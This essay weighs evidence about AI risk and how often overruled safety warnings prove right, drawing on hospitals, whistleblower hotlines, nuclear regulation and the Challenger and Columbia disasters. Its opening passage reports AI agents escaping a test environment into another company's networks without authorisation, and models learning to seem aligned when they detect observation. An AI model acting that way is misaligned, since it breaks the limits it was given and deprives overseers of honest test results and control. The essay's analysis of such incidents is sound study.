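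An example came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ball had just joined OpenAI, and he didn't change his standard. In *On the Loose*, an essay he published that September, he called the episode an early example of an AI system that had "gone rogue", without any human's knowledge or approval. A year earlier he had told 80,000 Hours that the risk of a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity "seems low to me", though not zero.

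The incident meets Ball's test as he worded it, because people who fear losing control of AI have long predicted that capable systems would get around restrictions that blocked a task. It doesn't meet a stricter version. Ball pointed out that the agents didn't copy their weights (the numbers that make up a model) or look for other computers to run on, as a system trying to survive shutdown might have done.

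He still thinks human extinction is unlikely, and that is consistent with taking the incident seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an incident was four times as likely to happen by 2026 if the fears about extinction are well founded as if they aren't. Someone who gave those fears a 5% chance of being well founded should now give them 17%, a large change, but still well short of "likely".

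Ball's other evidence in 2024 was that OpenAI had released very capable models without a notable safety incident. If that counted in the company's favour, a notable incident has to count against it. How much a clean record should count depends on how many incidents outsiders hear about. Suppose a careless company has a 60% chance of a notable incident in a given year and a careful one has a 20% chance. If outsiders hear about every incident, an apparently clean year halves the odds that the company is careless. If they hear about only one in four, it lowers those odds by about a tenth.

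In September 2026 Ball told Axios that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. He called this "the big issue", and said that other companies were in the same position and that he wanted OpenAI to have such a policy. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, OpenAI had also decided not to disclose the "Wiki Incident", which came before the Hugging Face break-in. Both facts make an absence of publicly reported incidents less reassuring, though neither shows that the company was hiding anything in 2024.

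Clean test results may also be losing value. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are getting so good at recognising when people are watching them that they will increasingly seem aligned even when they aren't. If a misaligned model passes a test 95% of the time and an aligned one 99%, a pass is almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.96 for misalignment, while a failure has a ratio of 5. This bears on another of Ball's reasons for optimism in 2024, that models had so far become better aligned as they grew.

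Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, has suggested something close to Ball's rule of trusting actions over claims. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Requiring that behavior be verifiable improves on Ball's rule because it excludes actions that outsiders know of only from the company's own account.

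It is still unclear whether Ball was right that safety work does better when a company spreads it through every team. OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team two years before the break-in, but that team researched how to control future systems and didn't guard test environments, so nobody knows whether keeping it would have helped. Anthropic, which Ball had praised in 2024 for making safety the whole company's job, also had escapes that summer. This is some evidence that integration isn't enough, but not that a separate team is better. A company can also do both, as one commenter told Ball in 2024. A proper comparison would need companies with similar models and different structures that were equally frank about what went wrong.

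Leike's forecast that OpenAI wouldn't be ready has held up better. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Given his position, this is good support for Leike's view of how hard the problem would be. It is much weaker support for Leike's claim that the company had put products ahead of safety, since a company could have tried its best and still not been ready.

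Ball's account of AI companies has become more worried since he decided to join one. Before he started, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected to find "good faith disagreements" at OpenAI, not the villainous conspiracy some critics imagine. But he also said people in the labs weren't quite sure they had a plan for self-improving AI, or that they would follow one if they did, and he called that concern legitimate. He said the next few years might have to be about action more than commitments. He had made sure he could publish without OpenAI's editorial review, so his public statements are somewhat better evidence of what he thinks, though he still has an employer to consider.

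In August, Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the Hugging Face agents had acted in ways their operators "did not anticipate or authorize", and that people were right to worry about superintelligent AI outside human control. His team nonetheless ranks the concentration of power as the largest long-run risk. He went further in *On the Loose*, arguing that there will inevitably be AI agents that pay for their own computing and that nobody can simply switch off. He wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

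In the same essay, Ball apologised for having said too little about AI agents beyond anyone's control. He wrote that he and many colleagues in AI policy had censored themselves, especially in 2024 and 2025, when anyone who acknowledged a serious risk from AI got called a "doomer". His public optimism in those years is therefore weaker evidence of what he privately believed than it seemed at the time. But he didn't take back anything he had written about Leike or the Superalignment team.

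By October he was telling a Harvard audience that he expected such incidents "to worsen in severity, scale, and speed", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He still rejected the idea that machines will inevitably push people aside, partly because far fewer people had lost their jobs than believers in that idea would once have predicted for systems like today's. He accepted that he could be wrong, and again said what would count against his view, such as companies run by AI starting to beat those run by people.

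## How often raised concerns turn out to be right

The boiler company and its percentages are fictional, but hospitals, hotline operators and a nuclear regulator have counted how often real concerns prove correct. Their figures are a better starting point than a guess, provided the reader knows what each percentage measures.

The boiler team warns about 60% of flawed models (its *hit rate*) and 15% of sound ones (its *false-alarm rate*). The director's 17% is the *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that turn out to be right. It depends on how common flaws are as well as on the team's two rates. The table shows results for a much better team, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, at four companies that each design 100,000 models.

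| Share of models with a flaw | Correct warnings | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The team is equally good in every row. A manager at the fourth company could truthfully complain that 98% of the team's warnings are false, even though the team misses only one flaw in ten.

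Most of the counts below are positive predictive values, meaning the share of raised concerns that proved right. Organisations open a file when somebody raises a concern, so dangers that everybody missed aren't counted, and the figures can't show how good people are at spotting dangers. They can still give an outsider a starting estimate. If 40% of concerns of some kind prove right, she can start by giving the next one of that kind about a 40% chance of being right. She shouldn't then raise the estimate because someone has given a warning, since the 40% already takes that into account.

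### Worried nurses and worried families

*Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015), a review of what triggers nurses' worry, reports that nurses often notice a patient getting worse through intuition rather than routine measurements. Many hospitals' warning systems therefore accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 22 articles, found that the meaning of "worry" isn't always clear. One Dutch scale for nurses' worry covers nine signs, from the patient's breathing to the nurse's subjective observations.

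In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient from the start of every shift. They collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts and concluded that worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours. They recorded only 169 outcome events, or about one for every 184 patient-shifts. With events that rare, a nurse's worry would need a likelihood ratio of about 183 to be right half the time. The team in the table has a ratio of 18, so its warnings would be right about 9% of the time on these wards.

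The study tracked transfers to intensive care, but a nurse who tells a doctor she is worried may cause the transfer that is then counted as evidence that she was right. Three reviewers also evaluated the cases, which helps guard against this.

England has much larger numbers from Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff ask a different team for an urgent review. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. The share of callers who were right depends heavily on the definition of "right":

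| Definition of a correct call | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| The patient needed a transfer to intensive, specialist or other enhanced care | 574 | 4% |
| The review of an acute deterioration led to a transfer or another change in treatment | 2,504 | 19% |
| The call related to acute deterioration | 4,336 | 32% |
| The call related to acute deterioration or another clinical concern | 7,676 | 57% |

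Of the calls from staff, 60% were about acute deterioration, compared with 29% of those from families and 20% of those from patients. Families and patients may have used the line more for other problems, such as poor communication (about a quarter of all calls), so these figures don't show that staff are twice as good at spotting deterioration.

People are supposed to use Martha's Rule when they think nobody is responding to their worry, so these calls resemble warnings that managers have overruled more closely than the other cases counted here do. In almost a fifth of the calls, a second team changed the patient's treatment because of an acute deterioration.

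The figures also allow a rough test of one kind of reassurance. Hospitals routinely combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had a score on file before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those calls led to a change in care. When the score was high enough, 82% did. So the score was informative, but a reassuring one was a poor reason to dismiss a caller. (It may still be reliable for the great majority of patients, about whom nobody calls.)

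The total has since passed 19,000 calls, with a record 1,678 in July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). That total was published without outcomes, and NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing its releases with one another, so the percentages above may not apply to the newer calls.

### Company hotlines

The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* from NAVEX, which sells systems for staff to report misconduct, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Among reports with enough information to judge, investigators at the median organisation found 44% correct or partly correct, down from 46% the year before.

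Investigators upheld between 28% and 62% of reports at the middle half of organisations, and 8% or less at a tenth of them. Across all organisations, they upheld 83% of reports of an imminent threat, 69% of those about product quality and safety, 64% of those about health and safety, and 16% of those about retaliation. At the median organisation, they upheld 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful, but they are also harder to question. Only 31% of anonymous reports at the median organisation had a follow-up from the person who made them.

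These organisations are judging their own cases. Suppose half of all retaliation reports are true. If investigators uphold only 30% of the true reports, because a manager's motive is hard to prove, and 2% of the false ones, they will uphold 16% overall, the figure NAVEX reports. But if they uphold 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, they will reach the same 16% when only about 9% of reports are true. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these is happening.

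Some of the rates also change too quickly to reflect only how good people's judgement is. Investigators upheld 61% of accounting reports in 2024 and 46% in 2025. Changes in what people report, or in how organisations investigate it, are more likely explanations than accountants becoming that much worse at spotting fraud in a year.

### Nuclear concerns

Over five years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside judge, substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about firms that handle nuclear materials, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. In 2024 the figures were 18% and 39%, though some of that year's concerns were still open.

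The NRC's 22% is only half of NAVEX's 44%, although one might expect an outside judge to uphold more concerns than companies do. The two groups of concerns differ, so the gap doesn't show that companies are generous to their critics. If a plant fixes a problem as soon as an engineer mentions it, she has no reason to go to the regulator, so the NRC may get more than its share of doubtful and disputed cases. Its totals also include wrongdoing that companies reported about their own people.

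The substantiation rate also depends on whether concerns or whole allegations are counted. Someone who contacts the NRC typically raises one to three concerns. NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026), which runs to May 2026, counts an allegation as substantiated if at least one of its concerns was. If each concern had an independent 22% chance of being right, an allegation containing three would have a 53% chance of counting as substantiated. Both percentages would be accurate, so each side in a dispute could cite the one that supported its case.

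A concern that hasn't been proven may still be right. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the previous year's complaints that employers had punished people for raising safety concerns. Most of the complaints that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had met the NRC's initial test and were closed, 83% had ended because the person withdrew the complaint before the NRC reached a conclusion.

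### When a large number of reports is a good sign

Boards often see how many concerns people raised before they learn how many were right. A low number isn't necessarily good news, because people may be too frightened to speak up.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies and found that companies that used their reporting systems more actively faced fewer major lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. In an earlier article for NAVEX Global (2018), they reported that an increase in use of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely companies differ) was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. Many executives had told them that their goal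 was zero reports, but they pointed out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling its staff that the system exists.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems and can instead show that managers are trying to deal with problems early. The first claim is convincing, but the second is harder to establish because companies with busy reporting systems also tend to be older and more profitable. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes the researchers' finding that companies with rapid growth, weak governance or weak internal controls use their systems less. A well-run company might therefore get more reports and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. A firmer test would introduce hotlines earlier at some companies,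 chosen at random, and compare their results with the others'.

According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, "active use" combines how many people report, how much information they give and how often management follows up. The benefit might therefore come mostly from the follow-up, so a board that collects reports without reading them shouldn't expect fewer lawsuits.

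The NRC treats a high number of allegations as a possible bad sign. This need not contradict Stubben and Welch, because the NRC is counting people who went outside the company, and they may have been afraid to speak inside it. In 2024 it received three allegations from workers at the typical reactor site and 20 from workers at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, up from four the year before. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the plant's operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up the chain of command.

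The Quad Cities plant in Illinois had a similar jump, from three allegations to 11, but inspectors interviewed 179 people there and concluded that staff were comfortable raising concerns. So the increase apparently signaled trouble at only one of the two plants, and the NRC could tell which only by inspecting on site.

### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

When people act on a warning, the problem it predicted may never happen. This can badly distort a safety team's record, and more so as managers get better at listening.

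The original boiler team gave 1,380 warnings, of which 240 (17%) were correct. Suppose that half of flawed models would injure somebody if nobody fixed them. If the company overruled every warning, 120 of the 240 flawed models would injure people. Someone who counted a warning as right only when an injury followed would then say that 9% were right.

Now suppose the managers are good judges and heed 90% of the correct warnings but only 10% of the mistaken ones. They overrule 24 correct warnings and 1,026 mistaken ones, and 12 of the boiler models in question injure somebody. Only about 1% of the overruled warnings have come true, and that share would fall to zero if the managers heeded every correct warning. They may conclude that the team is hopeless, although it has just helped them fix 216 flawed boilers.

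An organisation can reduce the problem by checking for the flaw itself, without waiting for someone to be hurt. If the boiler company replaces a valve because of a warning, it can run the old valve cold in a laboratory to see whether it sticks. Hotline investigators do something similar when they check whether the reported facts are true, regardless of any harm that followed.

Doctors can't treat a patient and also find out what would have happened without treatment. Counting changes in care, as NHS England does, is a sensible compromise, but it can overstate how often callers are right. At least 444 of the changes were scans, blood tests and other investigations, which doctors sometimes order to rule out a danger. Counting deaths would understate how often callers are right, because it would leave out those whose patients were saved by the second team.

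### Crying wolf

Even if each warning is worth hearing, people may stop listening to a safety team that gives too many. This is the best practical argument for a quieter team, and the boiler example shows when it holds. Suppose a quieter team would warn about 40% of flawed models and 3% of sound ones. It would catch 160 of the 400 flawed models, compared with the original team's 240, but 41% of its warnings would be right instead of 17%. If the director acts on every warning, she should prefer the original team. But if that team's false alarms lead her to act on only half of its warnings, she would fix only 120 flawed models, fewer than the 160 she would fix by acting on all of the quieter team's warnings.

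So the objection depends on how much false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. The medical and hotline figures are more relevant to the burden of answering concerns than to whether people tire of them. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on a scale for nurses' intuition, notes that a widely used British score based on vital signs can produce many false positives and extra work. It adds that the score can also miss a patient having a heart attack, so making it less sensitive would risk missing more patients.

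Martha's Rule gives some reason to think that responding to imperfect warnings can be manageable. Two thirds of its calls don't concern acute deterioration, yet hospitals received only 1,180 calls in March 2026, compared with roughly 1.5 million admissions a month. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no additional clinical staff. Some of those calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care. These numbers are small, though, and a service with twenty times as many calls might well have more trouble.

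In 2025 the median organisation's hotline reports rose from 1.57 to 1.65 per 100 employees, and the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. NAVEX links the two, but a 5% rise in reports seems too small to explain a 33% rise in delay by itself. NAVEX also suggests that cases were more complex and that AI tools may have added steps. Whatever the cause, a queue can do some of the same damage as fatigue, because correct warnings have to wait behind mistaken ones.

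Fatigue is also partly under the listener's control. The villagers in the fable can only run up the hill or stay at home, but a board can start with a phone call or an afternoon's test and save larger responses for concerns that survive it. It can then tolerate many more false alarms than if every warning stopped a launch.

### Reassurances, and dangers with no record

All these counts measure how often people who raised concerns were right, not how often managers' reassurances were, so they can't show which side an outsider should trust more. The share of reports left unproven doesn't measure the reliability of reassurances either, because managers don't deny every report that reaches a hotline.

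A reassurance score would also need careful reading. The first boiler managers vouched for 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. Out of 8,000 models, they would give 7,540 reassurances, and about 96% of these would be correct. A manager who vouched for every model without looking would be right 95% of the time, because most boilers are sound. Comparing the managers' 96% with the safety team's 17% is therefore misleading, since rare dangers make warnings look worse than they are and reassurances look better. A fairer test would be to have somebody else re-examine a random sample of cases in which a manager had dismissed a concern.

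It is also unclear how far these figures apply to a new technology. A nurse's worry concerns a patient she can see, and it often becomes clear within a day whether she was right. A hotline report usually describes something that has already happened, and half of organisations typically close a case within four weeks. Most importantly, hospitals have seen enough patients deteriorate to know roughly how common it is, but nobody has comparable figures for a kind of accident that has never happened. The positive predictive value of warnings about such an accident could be anywhere in the table's range, or below it.

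The figures are more useful for some claims about new technology than for others. Leike's complaint about computing power resembles a hotline report, so an outsider who knew nothing else might reasonably start near the hotline rates, then adjust for what Kahn's six sources said. His forecast that OpenAI wouldn't be ready has no comparable group of past reports, so the 44% success rate for reports of fraud, bullying and blocked fire exits doesn't help estimate how likely it is to be right.

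## What the space disasters show, and the overruled warnings that came to nothing

Only two space shuttle missions ended in disaster, so nobody can calculate a rate from them the way hospitals and hotlines can from thousands of reports. But the official inquiries published who had warned whom, and when, in far more detail than outsiders usually get. Ball's reader had these disasters in mind when accusing him of siding with management.

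### What the engineers knew about the seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second meant as a backup for the first.

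The first people to object to this joint worked for NASA. Thiokol had expected pressure inside the booster to squeeze the joint shut, but in a 1977 test it pulled the joint open. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design alone. His branch chief then signed two memos objecting to the joint, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Thiokol's engineers didn't think the test showed a serious problem. Nine years later, Thiokol's engineers were alarmed and Marshall's managers weren't, so an outsider who always trusted one organisation over the other would have been wrong once.

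Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The gas first burned one in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, which landed safely. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup once the joint had flexed.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings in a laboratory and measured how quickly they sprang back when the metal moved away. In a real booster, the rings have to seal within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't recovered when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

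That July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but by October Boisjoly was complaining that managers weren't supporting it, and a colleague began his own report on it with the word "HELP!"

This warning named a part and explained how it would fail. Boisjoly had also put his fear in writing six months before anyone argued about the launch date, so that argument can't explain it. The evidence about cold was the weak point, because a shuttle launched at 75°F in October 1985 had also let gas past a seal.

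### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by phone with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, and Lund recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

The people listening asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data since October. In his account at the Online Ethics Center, he recalls that Thiokol's general manager gave him a scolding look for admitting it. Someone then brought up the warm flight. Boisjoly answered that the cold one had let far more soot through, but he had no further data.

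Better evidence was already in the flight records. The managers compared only the flights on which heat had affected the O-rings, and these were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights with no such damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

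If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, since the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. The pattern becomes visible when the undamaged flights are included, but nobody seems to have charted them that evening.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without that rule, and that the shuttle might not fly until April. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

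That was a fair criticism of the 53°F limit. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, who argued for delay, said he could see why NASA disputed it. But he couldn't understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature anyone had approved for the motor. Since the 53°F limit was poorly supported, it would have been better to look for a sounder one.

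Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot to argue against launching, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it. When the conference resumed, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

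### Who had to prove what

Lund later tried to explain to the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. He didn't notice until days afterwards that the burden of proof had been reversed.

This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Thiokol's engineers had no data from flights below 53°F. That gap weakened their case if they had to show that the launch was dangerous, but it was a reason not to launch if NASA had to show that it was safe. Reversing the burden could therefore change the decision without any new information about the O-rings.

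Failing to prove a danger is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the seals will fail, and that engineers with one evening to prepare could prove this only 5% of the time when it is true. If they fail to prove it, the chance falls to about 19%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held.

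NASA and Thiokol were also each relying on the other. Hardy wouldn't launch without Thiokol's agreement, and Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. Thiokol's managers may therefore have changed their minds partly because NASA was confident, and NASA then took the change as independent support. The next morning Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that the two organisations were unanimous, but he would have been wrong to count that as two separate opinions.

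The commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The record can't settle whether the managers were moved more by sincere deference to NASA's engineers or by a wish to keep the contract, because either motive would have led to the same decision.

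None of the four most senior officials the commission asked, including the launch director, had known that Thiokol objected. Late that evening Mulloy had telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss the weather where ships were due to recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He thought he and his colleagues had already settled the matter at the right level. Mulloy had argued about Thiokol's warning for two hours, but he didn't give the officials with the final say over the launch a chance to weigh it differently.

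### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman also wrote that people at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in the loss of the shuttle and its crew at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 100 figure came from working engineers and the 1 in 100,000 figure from management. He observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

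Feynman could compare these figures with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might lower the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

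The engineers didn't all agree, though. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's estimate was closer to management's 1 in 100,000 than to the consultant's, so people who build something may be nearly as optimistic about it as those who sell it.

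The shuttle's first 24 safe flights were only weak evidence against the engineers' estimate. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would return, and if it was 1 in 100,000, as management thought, this was almost certain. Someone who initially gave the engineers' figure a 10% chance of being right, and management's 90%, should still have given the engineers' figure about 8% after those flights. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times as likely if the engineers were right, so it should have raised that 8% to about 99%. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

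The risk that morning was much higher. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated how O-rings behave at different temperatures, using only records of flights before the accident. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to around 2%. Their figure for 31°F is an extrapolation, since no shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F, but NASA already had the data to quantify Boisjoly's concern.

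A 13% chance of failure also means the odds were nearly seven to one that Challenger's seals would hold. If they had held, the decision to launch would have been just as bad, but NASA could have cited a successful launch at a record low temperature against the next engineer who worried about the cold.

### How the damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she wanted an example of an organisation breaking its own rules. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". When she read the original documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had mostly followed its procedures and that the engineers had helped to decide, flight after flight, that the damage was acceptable.

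She called this the *normalization of deviance*. Each time the O-rings suffered damage that their designers hadn't expected, engineers and managers analysed it, found a reason to accept it and flew again. After enough safe returns, the damage no longer looked like a departure from the design. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three ways in which the warning signs lost their force:

- Some were mixed. An undamaged flight would follow a damaged one, so people thought they had fixed the problem.
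- Some were weak, because they came from circumstances that nobody expected to see again. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol noted that it had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history.
- Others became routine. Damage happened so often that it seemed to be how the boosters worked.

The commission's own evidence supports much of this. In February 1985 Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". That July, Mulloy formally listed O-ring damage as a problem to resolve before any launch, then waived the restriction six times in a row. In December a Thiokol engineer on the team trying to fix the joint wrote a memo asking for the problem to be marked as closed. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it". Boisjoly's chart on the night before the launch included his reasons for having been comfortable with earlier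 flights.

The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had themselves tolerated the danger earlier, letting 24 launches go ahead, several after serious damage. Mulloy treated the change in their position as a sign of inconsistency, but their earlier tolerance should have made their objection more persuasive, because it showed how rarely they objected. Even if such a team would object to only four in ten dangerous launches, and to one safe launch in 24, its objection would multiply the odds of danger by almost ten.

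Vaughan's account explains how people came to accept seal damage over the years better than it explains the decision on the night before the launch. By then the engineers who knew most about the seals no longer thought the damage was normal, and the forecast was far colder than for any earlier shuttle launch. Habit may explain why managers found the launch reasonable, but they had just heard two hours of arguments against it.

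### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the fuel tank. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a case study by NASA (2013). Staff noticed the strike on film the next day and circulated the pictures. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and all of those shuttles had returned.

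Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken, to see whether this piece had damaged it. In their report, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the investigators counted three separate requests and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Mission managers turned down or failed to pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia came back through the atmosphere, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

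The engineers were asking for a way to find out whether the wing was broken, not claiming to know that it was, so their request was easier to justify than Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Taking a few photographs would have been a small burden when a shuttle and seven lives were at risk. The managers argued that nobody could do anything about a damaged wing in orbit, which was their only argument that would have justified refusing the request if true. The investigators later concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew.

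Managers had again shifted the burden of proof to the engineers, asking them to show that they needed the pictures when the best evidence of a need would have been the pictures themselves. The managers were confident that the wing was sound partly because they had seen no evidence of damage, but they had declined to get the pictures that might have shown it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". The board also wrote in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. The people who raised the alarm were mostly engineers studying the foam strike rather than safety staff, so an outsider reassured by the safety department's silence would have been misled. The board called for a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme.

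The board found the same faults that Vaughan had found in Challenger, but this doesn't independently confirm her theory, because she joined the board's staff and wrote one of the report's chapters. The board did have its own investigators and a great deal of new evidence, and its findings about the refused requests don't depend on her theory.

### What a disaster can't show

Anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today knows what happened six months later, which makes it almost impossible to read it as Lund did. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how the event had ended and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had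 been. People who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely and saw the facts pointing towards it as more relevant.

Hindsight affects testimony too. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would never have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation, and Lucas said he would have objected had he known how many engineers opposed the flight. The commission concluded that officials who knew all the facts would very probably have waited. That may be right, but hardly anyone would tell a public inquiry after seven deaths that he would have gone ahead anyway. Mulloy did know about the recommendation, and he favoured launching.

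The other difficulty is *selection on the outcome*, which means studying only cases that ended in disaster. The boiler company whose managers listened well overruled 1,050 warnings, and 12 of the models they concerned later injured somebody. A newspaper that looked into those 12 would find each time that an engineer had been right and a manager had dismissed her warning. It would have no reason to look into the other 1,038 overruled warnings, of which 1,026 were mistaken.

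Studying disasters can show how often somebody gave a warning beforehand, as Noort and colleagues' cockpit recordings did, but not how often people give similar warnings when no disaster follows. Vaughan notes that many of the shuttle's parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. If engineers wrote worried memos about many of these parts, most of the memos probably never received outside attention because no disaster followed.

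The night before the Challenger launch, managers made the mistake of looking only at the flights with damaged O-rings. People who cite Challenger and Columbia to show that safety staff are usually right make a similar mistake when they leave out the uneventful flights.

The two disasters show that competent managers can overrule a warning that is correct, specific and well supported, and they show some of the ways this happens. But they can't show how often overruled warnings turn out to be right.

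### Overruled warnings with no disaster

In June 2006, three years after the Columbia disaster, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both voted "no-go" at the review before shuttle flight STS-121. They were worried about foam on parts of the fuel tank that NASA hadn't yet redesigned. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections and decided to launch anyway. The shuttle took off on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later.

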